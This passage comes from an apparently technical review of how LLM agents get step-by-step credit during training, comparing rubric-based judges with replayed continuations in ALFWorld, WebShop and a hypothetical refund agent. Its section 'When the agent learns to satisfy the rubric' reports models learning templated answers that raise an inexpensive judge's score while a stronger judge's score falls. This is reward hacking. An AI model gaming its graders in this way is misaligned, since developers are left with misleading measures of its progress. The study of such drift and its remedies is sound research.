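The training code can also introduce bias when it turns scores into credit, as it did when Fan and colleagues compared every WebShop step with the overall average. In the first round of training, that average was 0.20, while searches scored 0.46 and purchases 0.08, because the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product. In a trial run, episodes ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds. Scoring each step more often would not have helped.

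### When the scores are tied

Continuations and judges both produce ties, and more sampling resolves only some of them. When two steps each have a success rate of one half, groups of eight continuations from each will tie in number of successes about 20% of the time. With 32 in each group, this falls to about 10%. If one step is better, enough continuations will eventually reveal the difference.

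A rubric with yes-or-no criteria can give two steps the same score even when one is more useful. If looking up an order and greeting the customer each meet one criterion with the same weight, they get equal credit, although the lookup raises the success rate by 0.50 and the greeting doesn't change it. In the method of Xie and colleagues, a step gets no rubric credit if it earns the same score in every attempt. This is sensible when all the attempts did equally well at that step, but the scores can also match because the criteria are too coarse to tell the attempts apart. Calling the judge again rarely breaks a tie, because it almost always gives the same verdict. A more detailed rubric could break it, and so could a judge that returns probabilities, although a small difference in probability is not necessarily a difference in usefulness.

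### Reducing a judge's bias

A second judge helps only where its mistakes differ from those of the first. Xie and colleagues replaced the original judge with each of two other models. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 72.5% for the original judge and 69.0% for a method that applied the rubric to the whole solution. Even a judge with 4 billion parameters improved training. However, all of these runs also rewarded correct final answers, which limits the damage a biased judge can do.

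A developer can use continuations to check whether a judge is biased, which takes much less computation than using them to assign all the credit. To find out whether the lookup deserves its criterion, the developer could run one pair from each of about 135 different episodes, rather than 135 pairs for every lookup, and this would give the right sign for an average effect of 0.1. The check takes 270 continuations in total, compared with 8,100 to credit every step of a single 30-step episode.

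## Whether rubric scores match replayed outcomes on the same steps

The most direct way to check a judge is to compare its scores for a set of steps with the results of replaying those steps. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) does this in ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replay works well there because the same commands always lead back to the same state. But replay only estimates what a step contributed, so when it disagrees with a judge, either could be wrong. It therefore helps to know how consistent the replay estimates are when replay is repeated on the same steps.

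### How well replay agrees with itself

Haiyue Zhang chose four steps from each of 43 episodes, spread from beginning to end, for a total of 172 steps. Each step had five candidate actions: the agent's original action and four valid alternatives that the same model had proposed from that state. The agent continued to the end of the episode 16 times from each action. A second set of continuations repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds. The two sets, or banks, contain 27,520 continuations and took 28 hours on an A100 GPU.

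If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate after the original action and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the rates after the alternatives, the step's credit in one bank is

$$\hat A = \hat p_0 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \hat p_k.$$

This is a difference between actions, as in forking, except that every alternative counts equally, however rarely the agent would choose it. With perfectly precise measurements, both banks would give each step the same credit. The actual agreement depends on how one measures it:

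| Measure of agreement between the banks | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all 172 steps | 0.736 | 0.554 to 0.835 |
| Spearman correlation, all 172 steps | 0.330 | 0.134 to 0.517 |
| Spearman correlation within an episode (median) | 0.600 | 0.316 to 0.800 |

The Pearson correlation uses the size of each step's credit, while the Spearman correlation uses only the steps' ranks by credit. A few large effects can therefore produce a high Pearson correlation even if the other steps are ranked randomly. Suppose two banks credit the refund agent's lookup with 0.50 and 0.45. One bank gives four unimportant steps 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, and the other gives them the same values in reverse order. The Pearson correlation is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is zero.

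In ALFWorld, too, replay probably found the few steps with large effects fairly consistently but could not reliably rank the rest. Only 1 of the 172 credits in the first bank, and 3 in the second, had an interval that excluded zero. As the first bank grew from one continuation per action to 16, its Pearson correlation with the full second bank rose from 0.236 to 0.736, but its Spearman correlation rose only from 0.236 to 0.330.

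Agreement within episodes looks better, but it covers only 29 of the 43 episodes. In the other 14, at least one bank gave all four steps the same credit, so there was no order to compare. Of the 258 pairs of steps in the 43 episodes, 108 tied in at least one bank. The banks agreed on the order of 103 of the remaining 150, or 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the survey of credit methods, Chenchen Zhang recommends that replay studies repeat nominally identical runs to measure this "replica noise floor". Without that measurement, a reader could blame a judge for disagreements that come from noise in the replays. Even a judge that scored every step's true effect correctly would not match either bank perfectly.

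### How closely the judge follows replay

The judge in the audit was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored each step 1, 0 or −1. Haiyue Zhang adapted its instructions from a method for tool-using agents. That method also gives the judge the correct tool calls, but ALFWorld has no such annotations, so the judge in the audit scored steps without them.

The audit also tested a form of hindsight credit that needs no judge. This method gives the agent's own model the episode's outcome, then measures the probability the model assigns to each action the agent took, relative to the average over the episode.

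The main comparison used an older set of replays that covered more steps (1,768), with the same five-action design but only three continuations per action. It excluded another 266 steps because the model did not propose four different valid alternatives. For each episode, Haiyue Zhang calculated the Spearman correlation between a signal's scores and the replay credit, then took the median over episodes.

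For the judge, the median was 0.114, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.168 over 32 episodes. The audit compared this with chance by shuffling the judge's scores among the steps of each episode 10,000 times. Shuffled scores rarely did as well (*p* = 0.0024 after correction for testing two signals). Hindsight credit had a median of 0.019 and did not clearly do better than its own shuffled scores. The audit did not test the difference between the two signals, so these results don't establish that the judge is better.

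An older test was less favourable to the judge. It compared each episode's correlation with the correlation from a single archived shuffle of the same scores. The judge's median gain was 0.026, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.266, which includes zero. This is weak evidence against the judge, because a single shuffle makes the comparison noisy. In simulations where three-level scores had a true correlation of about 0.4 with the steps' effects, the older test detected the relationship 56% of the time, while the test with many shuffles detected it 90% of the time.

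The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported that no signal beat chance. It counted a signal as failing if its interval overlapped with the interval for its shuffled scores, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. The October revision reports a small positive correlation for the judge but does not settle whether the judge did better than the archived shuffled scores.

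The correlation of 0.114 is low, probably in part because the replays are noisy. With three continuations for each of five actions, a single lucky success among the 15 gives a step nonzero credit, either +1/3 if it followed the original action or −1/12 if it followed an alternative. Of the 540 steps with nonzero credit, 509 would have had nonzero credit no matter which of the five actions their successes had followed. Only 24 of the 1,768 steps had an interval that excluded zero.

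In one episode, the agent kept repeating a command to take a cloth after the environment returned "Nothing happens." Replay gave three of these attempts credits of +0.333, −0.167 and +0.250. A judge that rated all three useless would probably have been right, but its scores would have matched the replay credits poorly. Haiyue Zhang tried to correct the correlation for replay noise, but withdrew the correction when it failed its validation tests.

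The correlation could also overstate how well the judge assesses individual steps. For example, the judge might score commands that pick up objects higher than commands that move around. If picking up objects also tends to help more, the scores will correlate with replayed outcomes even if the judge cannot distinguish useful objects from useless ones. The kind of step accounted for a large share of the variation in the scores that Fan and colleagues studied. Shuffling scores only among steps of the same kind would test whether the correlation comes from more than the kind of step, but the audit shuffled them across all the retained steps of an episode.

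The deeper replays, with 16 continuations per action, were inconclusive. The judge's median correlation was 0.775, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.775, and only 13 of the 43 episodes counted toward the median. With three score levels and four steps per episode, the judge often gave every step the same score, which left no ranking to test.

A different question format might reduce these ties. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language model judges against known future rewards. When the stronger judge scored descriptions one at a time, it gave scores at the extremes of the scale so often that half of the pairs tied. When it ranked a group of descriptions together, only 2.7% tied. Both judges were also more accurate when asked which of two descriptions was better than when their separate scores were compared. Their accuracy was still modest, partly because the hand-written reward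 included details that the stated goal did not mention.

### Whether scores show where to change course

A score that correlates poorly with replay could still be useful for finding the step where a failed episode went wrong. Haiyue Zhang tested this on the 30 failed episodes. For each signal, Zhang took the lowest-scoring of an episode's four steps, switched to the alternative with the most successes in the first bank of continuations, and measured its success rate in the second bank. Using the same bank for both would overstate the success rate, because the alternative was chosen for its successes there.

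| How the step was chosen | Success with the original action | Success with the alternative | Gain from switching | Advantage over the random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.75% | 6.88% | 3.13 points | – |
| Lowest confidence | 1.67% | 10.21% | 8.54 points | 3.33 points |
| Lowest hindsight credit | 1.67% | 10.21% | 8.54 points | 3.33 points |
| Lowest judge score | 5.42% | 10.42% | 5.00 points | 3.54 points |

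Confidence here means the probability the agent's model assigned to its own action. Selecting steps by confidence gave the same step as hindsight credit in 23 of the 30 episodes, so their equal results are not independent. The 8.54-point gain has an interval of 0.6 to 20.6, so switching actions at the selected steps very likely helped. The advantage over the random step is uncertain for every signal. It could be from −2.1 to 13.3 points for confidence and hindsight credit, and from 0.0 to 9.0 for the judge.

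Switching at an average step accounts for 3.75 of the 8.54 points. Another 2.34 points arose because results after the switch were better at the steps selected by confidence than at the average step, and the remaining 2.45 because the original action did especially badly at those steps. Most of the gain therefore did not come from choosing a better place to switch. For the judge, the corresponding figures are 3.75, 2.55 and −1.30. Its gain was smaller because the original action did better than average at the selected steps, not because results after the switch were worse. The test shows that replay can find better actions, but not that a score reliably identifies where to look for them.

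The judge's result also depends heavily on how the experiment broke ties. In 27 of the 30 episodes, several steps tied for the lowest score, and the rule was to pick the earliest.

Haiyue Zhang estimated by simulation that if confidence had a 5-point advantage over the random step, 30 episodes would reveal it 46% of the time and 80 episodes 92% of the time. For the judge, 30 episodes would reveal a 5-point advantage 99% of the time, which suggests that its true advantage is smaller. However, the simulation added the advantage even to episodes where the judge and the random rule had chosen the same step and action.

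A follow-up used hindsight credit to choose from all the eligible steps in the same 30 episodes, 36 to 50 in each, instead of only four. Choosing the alternative by its replayed successes gained 0.8 points over taking the first alternative on the list (interval −1.3 to 3.8), compared with 7.5 points in the original data. The two experiments used different steps, so the smaller figure does not refute the larger one, but it is a reason not to expect 8.54 points elsewhere.

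Haiyue Zhang also trained seven versions of the agent, including one on judge credit, one on replay credit and one on final results alone. No version reliably beat the untrained agent, which solved 42% of 128 new tasks, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. The versions also received different amounts of training, from 8 to 112 updates per round, because the code dropped steps with zero credit. A clear difference might therefore have come from the amount of training rather than the quality of the credit.

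These results come from one small agent, one environment and one adapted judge with three score levels. A judge that uses a detailed rubric or returns probabilities might do better. The environment did not change during the audit, so the results provide no evidence about which kind of credit remains valid after an update.

### Replaying only the steps a judge selects

A judge can also save computation by deciding which steps are worth replaying. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that browses the web and works with files. Their method starts from the agent's failed episodes:

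1. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternatives to each action.
2. The same model, now acting as a judge, scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. Its rubric gives 35% of the weight to correct code and 25% to relevance. The rest goes to logical progress, use of information and planning.
3. A step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
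4. The agent takes each high-scoring alternative and finishes the task by itself.
5. If it succeeds, training teaches the agent to prefer that alternative to the original action.

The agent runs its own continuations, so the method rejects alternatives that only a stronger model could build on. Like the consensus filter in mathematics, it keeps only examples that pass both tests. Li, Zeng and colleagues also trained agents with each test removed and measured their accuracy on 103 text questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires research with several tools.

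| Tests for a training example | Accuracy | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before this training) | 35.9% | – |
| Judge only | 43.6% | 4,126 |
| Continuations only | 48.5% | 1,967 |
| Judge and continuations | 49.5% | 671 |

In this method, continuations account for most of the accuracy, and the judge makes them practical by leaving far fewer steps to replay. Using both improved accuracy by 5.9 points, or about six questions, over the judge alone, but by only one question over continuations alone. The judge's scoring used about 141 million tokens per round, and the selected continuations used only about 27 million more.

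About one in six of the judge's examples held up when tested with continuations. The judge may still have been right about the rest, because an alternative that raises the success rate from 5% to 25% is very useful, but a single continuation from it fails three times out of four.

Surviving the replay doesn't prove that a step was critical either, because the method never reruns the original action. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of finishing a task whatever it does at a step. If all five alternatives score well, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, in which case the step will look critical even though it made no difference. Haiyue Zhang's audit avoids this by rerunning the original action as often as each alternative.

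Checking the judge's suggestions with continuations can filter out bad ones but can't recover good ones the judge missed. When Li, Zeng and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, accuracy on the easiest GAIA questions fell from 61.5% to 53.3%, although they still used continuations to check every example.

### Replaying the steps where the agent is unsure

A method can also choose steps without a judge. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They first measured how much the choice of action mattered at 294 points in the agents' episodes. At each point they sampled several actions, continued from each one with the model's most probable choices, and calculated the standard deviation of the results. The choice made almost no difference at more than half of the points, but the standard deviation was above 0.4 at about 10% of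 them.

This measurement takes too many runs to repeat throughout training, so CARL uses the agent's uncertainty as a substitute. It samples *N* actions *Y*<sub>i</sub> at a state *s* and estimates the action entropy:

$$H(s) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi(Y_i \mid s).$$

The log-probability is an average per token, so long actions do not automatically count as uncertain. After a few complete attempts at a task, CARL starts each new continuation from the state with the fewest actions tried relative to its entropy. It averages the results up the tree that these attempts form and credits each action with the difference in average result between the states before and after it, as *VinePPO* does. The update ignores states where the agent tried only one action.

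With a 4-billion-parameter model, CARL reached 60.5% accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 59.5% for GRPO. Both generated about the same number of actions, but CARL trained on 60% fewer. When Shen and colleagues chose the branching points at random, accuracy fell to 58.1%, below GRPO. The choice of branching points evidently matters in this setting, and this result supports choosing steps by uncertainty better than the ALFWorld recovery test does.

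Uncertainty is still only weakly related to importance. A randomly chosen high-impact state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-impact one about 71% of the time. In the ALFWorld audit, the least confident 13.1% of steps included 11.9% of the steps with nonzero replay credit, which is no better than chance. The ALFWorld comparison is a weak test, because lucky successes produced many of the nonzero credits.

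Uncertainty more clearly misses mistakes that the agent makes confidently. The agent that kept trying to take the cloth gave the repeated command a probability above 99.99%. CARL would be unlikely to branch there, while a judge could see that the same command had already failed. A developer could choose steps flagged by either signal and add some random ones to find out what both miss. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measures the effect of intervening at every step, including those a trigger would have skipped.

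### How many replays it takes to recalibrate a judge

After the environment changes, a developer could replay a sample of steps and correct the judge where its scores don't match the replayed outcomes. How many steps the developer needs to replay depends on what they want to correct.

The easiest target is the average credit for one criterion. Suppose the refund tool has changed and a judge still credits the lookup with +0.50, although its effect is now zero. The developer can check this as before, with one pair of continuations from each of several episodes. If Δ is the judge's error and about half of the continuations succeed, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance that a 95% interval excludes the judge's value is roughly

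$$K \approx \frac{3.92}{\Delta^2}.$$

This is a stricter aim than getting the sign of an effect right, so it takes more pairs. A rubric with 15 criteria also needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because 15 separate tests would otherwise produce too many false positives.

| Judge's error | Pairs for one criterion | Pairs for 15 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16 | 435 |
| 0.20 | 99 | 2,685 |
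| 0.10 | 393 | 10,710 |

Correcting errors of 0.20 in all 15 criteria would take about five and a half hours on one GPU at the speed of the ALFWorld audit. That is little compute compared with most training runs, but continuations take much longer when an agent repairs software or browses live websites.

Rare criteria are harder to check. Each of the 15 criteria needs 179 examples at an error of 0.20, so if a criterion applies in only 2% of episodes, the developer needs almost 9,000 episodes to find enough examples. Running several pairs from each example would reduce the number of episodes needed, but the result would then depend more on a few particular situations.

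These samples can correct only the judge's average error. If the lookup still helps with old orders but not with new ones, subtracting that average gives the wrong credit in both cases. Checking whether a judge ranks individual steps correctly takes far more data. The older ALFWorld replays used 27,318 continuations from 50 episodes, yet the interval around the judge's correlation of 0.114 was 0.14 wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many episodes, or roughly 110,000 continuations.

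The judge's scores would do little to reduce this work. Statisticians often combine quick predictions for every case with slower measurements of a few. If the predictions and measurements have a correlation of *r*, combining them reduces the variance of an estimated average by a fraction of up to *r*². With a correlation of 0.114, the reduction is at most about 1%.

The developer also has to choose which steps to replay. Replaying only the steps the judge credits can reveal criteria that no longer matter, such as the lookup, but it won't reveal useful steps that the rubric leaves out. The sample therefore needs to include randomly chosen steps, even though most will have no measurable effect.

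## What happens to rubric credit when the environment changes

Most rubric criteria name a visible sign of progress, such as a completed lookup, because a judge cannot directly see whether a step raised the agent's chance of success. A criterion works as long as steps that show the sign also raise that chance. The environment can change so that a step still shows the sign but no longer helps, and the judge then credits it as before.

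In the refund example, the updated tool fetches the order itself and requires an authorisation code. But the record of a lookup is the same as before, so nothing in the step would lead a judge to change its verdict. The lookup is now a surface feature, a property of the record that often accompanies useful steps but does not make them useful.

Suppose that refunds under the new tool succeed 90% of the time if the agent gets a code and never if it doesn't, whether or not it looks up the order:

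| Step | Effect on success before the update | Effect after the update | Old rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | +0.50 | 0 | Credit | No credit |
| Requests an authorisation code | – | +0.90 | No credit | Credit |

Let *v(x)* be the credit for a step with the record *x*, and let Δ<sub>old</sub> and Δ<sub>new</sub> be the step's true effects before and after the update. The error in the credit after the update is

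$$v(x)-\Delta_{\text{new}}(x) = \bigl[v(x)-\Delta_{\text{old}}(x)\bigr] + \bigl[\Delta_{\text{old}}(x)-\Delta_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the judge's error before the update. The second comes from the update and is 0.50 for the lookup even if the old credit was perfect. Calling the judge more often doesn't reduce either one.

The harm from outdated rubric credit depends on what the credit is compared with and what else the agent learns from. If every attempt includes a lookup, a method that compares attempts gives none of them an advantage for it. TRCA, which applies rules written before training, compares steps taken in similar situations. Under its rules, the first lookup would earn 0.20, while a request for a code would match no rule and earn nothing. Until the agent gets its first code, every attempt also fails, so the final results contribute nothing to the update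 and the outdated criterion could be the main thing the agent learns from. Rubrics are most useful when every attempt fails, but that is also when there is the least other feedback to correct a wrong one.

### Crediting the authorisation request before it has worked

A developer who reads the new tool's documentation can replace the old criterion with "the agent obtains an authorisation code before it issues a refund". If the agent requests a code but enters it in the wrong field, the refund fails, but the judge can still credit the request. The agent can therefore start learning the new procedure before any episode has succeeded.

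The judge can only credit requests that the agent makes. If the agent requests a code in 1% of attempts, a training round of 128 attempts has a 72% chance of including at least one request. If the agent never requests a code, no form of step credit can reinforce the request, and the developer has to mention the code in the agent's instructions or show it an example.

The documentation also has to be accurate, and the judge has to apply it correctly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several evaluators with human labels on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The evaluators' agreement with the labels on whether the agent had followed company policy ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that calling every episode compliant would have scored. The strongest judge's agreement fell to 0.460 when it also received the policy document. The human annotators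 agreed with each other only 65–74% of the time, so the difficulty was partly that the question itself was hard to judge.

Giving the judge only the relevant passage may help. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in text written from a source. Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as judges given all of it. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. They did not test agents' actions, but the result suggests giving the refund judge the paragraph about authorisation codes instead of the whole manual.

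### Criteria written for the old environment

A criterion can be accurate on the episodes its author had in mind and fail on others. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility and then issue the refund. Eight coded rules checked the procedure but missed cases where the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy. Another rule, which required the agent to call the tools in a fixed sequence, caught all 50 of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct scripted runs. But on episodes from a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the other rules had passed. Some of those 27 may have contained real mistakes, but the rule evidently enforced one way of doing the task in addition to the task's requirements.

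Changed rules can make a criterion wrong even when the tools stay the same. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an account under review for referral abuse, with four points for "no violation" and three for misleading advertising. Under the earlier rule, the category with the most points determines the outcome, so the right decision is to take no action. An amended rule gives priority to any eligible category that calls for closing the account, so closure becomes the right decision on the same facts. A criterion that credits choosing the highest score would now reward the wrong decision.

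Developers can look for such criteria by checking the rubric against recent results. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *When the Critic Falls Behind* while repeatedly changing an agent's harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. After each round, a judge that could not see the outcomes marked every criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable in each new episode. The system then ranked the criteria, largely by how well violations separated failures from successes. Criteria became dormant when the failures they described disappeared, and the system retired those that stayed uninformative.

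For the refund agent, this procedure should eventually drop the lookup criterion, because refunds now succeed equally often with and without a lookup. But it needs some successes first, because no criterion can separate successes from failures while every refund fails for lack of a code.

On unseen tasks in five domains, Chen and colleagues' system averaged 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method. With a second model, the figures were 38.0% and 32.7%. The system's criteria guided changes to the harness and did not credit steps, and the competing methods differed from it in more than their use of criteria. The results therefore support updating criteria in general but don't show how much doing so improves step credit.

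DRACO writes new criteria for every group of attempts and drops any that no attempt failed, so the lookup criterion would disappear once every attempt included a lookup. But a criterion about authorisation might not replace it, because the judge's new criteria are based on the same assumptions as before.

Changing the criteria during training also has drawbacks. *EvoRubrics* needs about 80 judge calls per training step, compared with 32 for a fixed rubric with the same number of responses. Scores from different stages of training also become hard to compare, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), because a higher score may only reflect a change in the standard. The shop would need a separate measure, such as the share of correct refunds, to know whether its agent had improved.

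### Judges that assume the old environment

Rewriting a criterion may not be enough if the judge still relies on what it learned about how such tools usually work. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges grading answers to factual questions often failed to grade by the reference answer they were given when it contradicted what they had learned in training. A refund judge could likewise still credit the lookup after being told that the new tool fetches the order itself.

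No published experiment appears to have kept an agent's steps fixed, changed a tool or a rule, and measured the rubric credit for each step before and after. Two studies come close, but both measured verdicts on whole episodes.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gave four small, inexpensive judges the same records of agents' behaviour with different versions of a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so judges can evidently respond when told that a rule is different. But rewriting the policy without changing its meaning also changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess.

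In the other study, *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simple grid worlds in which an agent collects keys, opens doors and reaches a goal. They recorded a successful run, then changed the world so that replaying exactly the same actions failed. In one task, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and chooses the matching object at the end. Swapping the two objects at the end makes the same choice wrong. The judges saw pictures of both runs, along with a successful example, and had to accept the original run and reject the replay. The lookup presents a similar problem, because the action is the same and only its consequence has changed.

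Guessing would get at most 25% of the pairs right. GPT-5.4 got 32% of 432 pairs right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 9%. These low scores reflect more than one kind of mistake. In a smaller test with 12 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11 of the failed runs but accepted only 3 of the successful ones. Two Qwen models accepted every run, including the failed ones, which is the error an outdated criterion produces.

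Harmless changes also affected the verdicts. An earlier version of the benchmark, *GridWM-Judge*, tested 13 judges and found that their verdicts changed with the wording of the question, the order of the evidence and the appearance of the images. In the later tests by Zhang and colleagues, image noise changed whether a verdict was correct in 12% of comparisons, and reversing the order of the frames did so in 21%. Most of these changes cancelled out, so average accuracy rose by only 1.5 points with noise and fell by 4.1 points with reversed frames. None of the 180 individual comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An update that only rearranges a tool's replies could likewise move credit between steps at random.

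It is less clear that the judges' expectations caused the errors in the altered worlds. When GPT-5.4 received written facts about the run instead of pictures, its share of correct pairs rose from 47% to 77% on a set of 98. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 60% to 93% with the facts alone, and to 99% with both the facts and the pictures. Much of the difficulty therefore came from reading the images and working out the goal. With the facts in writing, the judges usually noticed that the same actions had led to a different result.

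### Evidence the judge does not receive

Mohammadi's support desk makes the effect of missing evidence easy to measure. The test set contains 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one deliberate fault each. In 200 of those copies, the agent makes a mistake such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount, but its final reply is identical to the one in the correct run.

A judge with 14 billion parameters, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it received was the same in both cases. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. However, it still missed 41 of the 50 cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply, so a judge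 may not check the evidence it receives.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 and found that access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. On a benchmark of factual claims, where chance is 0.5, the judges scored 0.57–0.59 without the source and 0.78–0.80 with it.

They also had a language model revise its answers using the judge's feedback. When the judge could not see the instructions the answers had to follow, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised the share to 87%. The experiment involved no training, but an agent that learns from such a judge could do worse than one that receives no step credit.

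More evidence does not always help, however, because the judge needs the particular fact that decides the case. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 records of agents using phone apps. Adding a written description of the screen to the screenshots barely affected accuracy, while changing the language model behind a given judging method moved it by 5.6 to 10.5 points. All of these judges already saw at least part of the record, so the description probably added little they needed.

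For the refund agent, that fact is the new tool's rejection message or its current list of required inputs. TRCA's rules use only the lookup's own reply, which doesn't show that the refund tool has changed. A judge that reads the whole record can see the later rejection and may work out that a code is missing, but it cannot observe what would have happened without the lookup.

One remedy is to let the judge inspect the environment. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 records from 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, or office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could then examine with tools. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct with the share of successes it accepted. Judges with tools averaged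 0.72, 0.13 higher than judges that only read the record.

Inspection would help a refund judge find out that the new tool requires a code. But Shi and colleagues left out highly time-sensitive research tasks and screens with unstable states, so their benchmark does not test how judges handle updates. Inspection can also require the same kind of replay as rollouts, though only once per episode. The final state shows whether the refund was correct, but not whether the lookup contributed to it. A judge could find that out by issuing one refund with the lookup and another without it, but it would then be running continuations, as rollout methods do.

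### How correct scores taught an agent to buy less

Even accurate scores can become bad credit if the formula that compares them does not suit the environment. DM-PRM, the method of Fan and colleagues that asks one yes-or-no question about each step, worked well in ALFWorld when it compared each score with the average over all steps. The same formula would have failed in WebShop, and the scores of the untrained agent show why:

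| ALFWorld action | Average score | WebShop action | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a lamp | 0.45 | Return to the search page | 0.47 |
| Pick up an object | 0.37 | Search | 0.46 |
| Put down an object | 0.37 | Open a product | 0.25 |
| Go somewhere | 0.26 | Select an option | 0.18 |
| Look around or examine | 0.09 | Buy | 0.08 |
| **All steps** | **0.15** | **All steps** | **0.20** |

In ALFWorld, the actions that complete a task score above average. In WebShop, the agent has to buy something to succeed, but purchases score low, which is fair for the ones an untrained agent makes. Comparing these scores with the average over all steps discourages buying in general and rewards searching in general, which is why purchases fell in the trial run.

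Fan and colleagues could identify the problem from the first round of attempts, before any training update. They repaired it by comparing each step only with others of the same kind:

$$c_{i,k} = \frac{p_{i,k}-\mu_{\kappa}}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}.$$

The formula stays the same except that *μ<sub>κ</sub>*, the average score for steps of the same kind, replaces the average over all steps. If purchases average 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a purchase of the right product scored at 0.90 gets a credit of +3.28, and a purchase of a wrong one scored at 0.05 gets −0.12. The credits for all purchases add up to zero, so the agent learns which product to buy without learning to buy more or less often. A click that does nothing counts as the most common kind of action on its page, because useless clicks in a group of their own would average zero credit instead of being penalized.

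Purchases did not fall in a trial run with this formula. Fan and colleagues also reduced the credit's weight to 0.3, because at full weight the agent did not learn to buy until late in training. The trained agents completed 72.2% of purchases correctly, compared with 59.1% for agents trained with GRPO alone.

The refund tool could cause the same reversal, although WebShop is a different environment from ALFWorld rather than an updated version of it. After the update, every refund call without a code fails. If these calls score 0.05, lookups score 0.80, and the mean and standard deviation across all steps are both 0.35, the general comparison gives a lookup +1.29 and a refund call −0.86. This teaches the agent to look up orders and issue fewer refunds. A developer could notice this by repeating the check after each update, which takes one round of attempts and no continuations.

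Comparing each step only with others of the same kind would remove the general reward for lookups, even if the judge still scored them too highly. It would also remove the general reward for requesting a code. The agent would then have to learn from final results that requesting a code is better than going without one, which it can't do until a refund succeeds. The fix would therefore lose part of the rewritten rubric's advantage.

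### When the agent learns to satisfy the rubric

A criterion can also stop indicating real progress when the environment stays the same but training changes the agent's behaviour. Training rewards any way of meeting the criterion, including ways its author did not foresee. The refund agent might learn to look up an order only for credit and ignore the result, so the lookup would no longer be a good sign of care.

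*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of drift in models trained to answer medical and scientific questions. An inexpensive judge scored the answers during training. Every 20 updates, that judge and a stronger one graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the two scores rose together until about 240 updates. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

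The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias would not explain why its score fell while the other score rose. Yang and colleagues also found that the answers increasingly followed similar templates. Such a template can meet a criterion like "well organised" on every question, regardless of the answer's content.

Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric, about 30% or 50% of the criteria, at each update. If *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 when the answer meets it, and *m<sub>k</sub>* is 1 when the criterion counts in this update, the reward is

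$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

The method scores all answers to the same question on the same selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because if three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. A second version therefore drops similar criteria together.

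Late in training, leaving out about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. The score on the science questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with all the criteria.

Randomly dropping the outdated lookup criterion would do little to correct it. The lookup would still earn credit whenever the criterion counts, so training would favor it less regularly but, on average, still favor it. A revised rubric can replace the criterion, though the measured benefit of one revision is small. *RARE* (2026) took a model that writes video scripts and continued training it from the same point with either the old rubric or a revised one. After 20 more updates, the model trained with the revised rubric scored 0.79 points higher.

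### Criteria about states instead of actions

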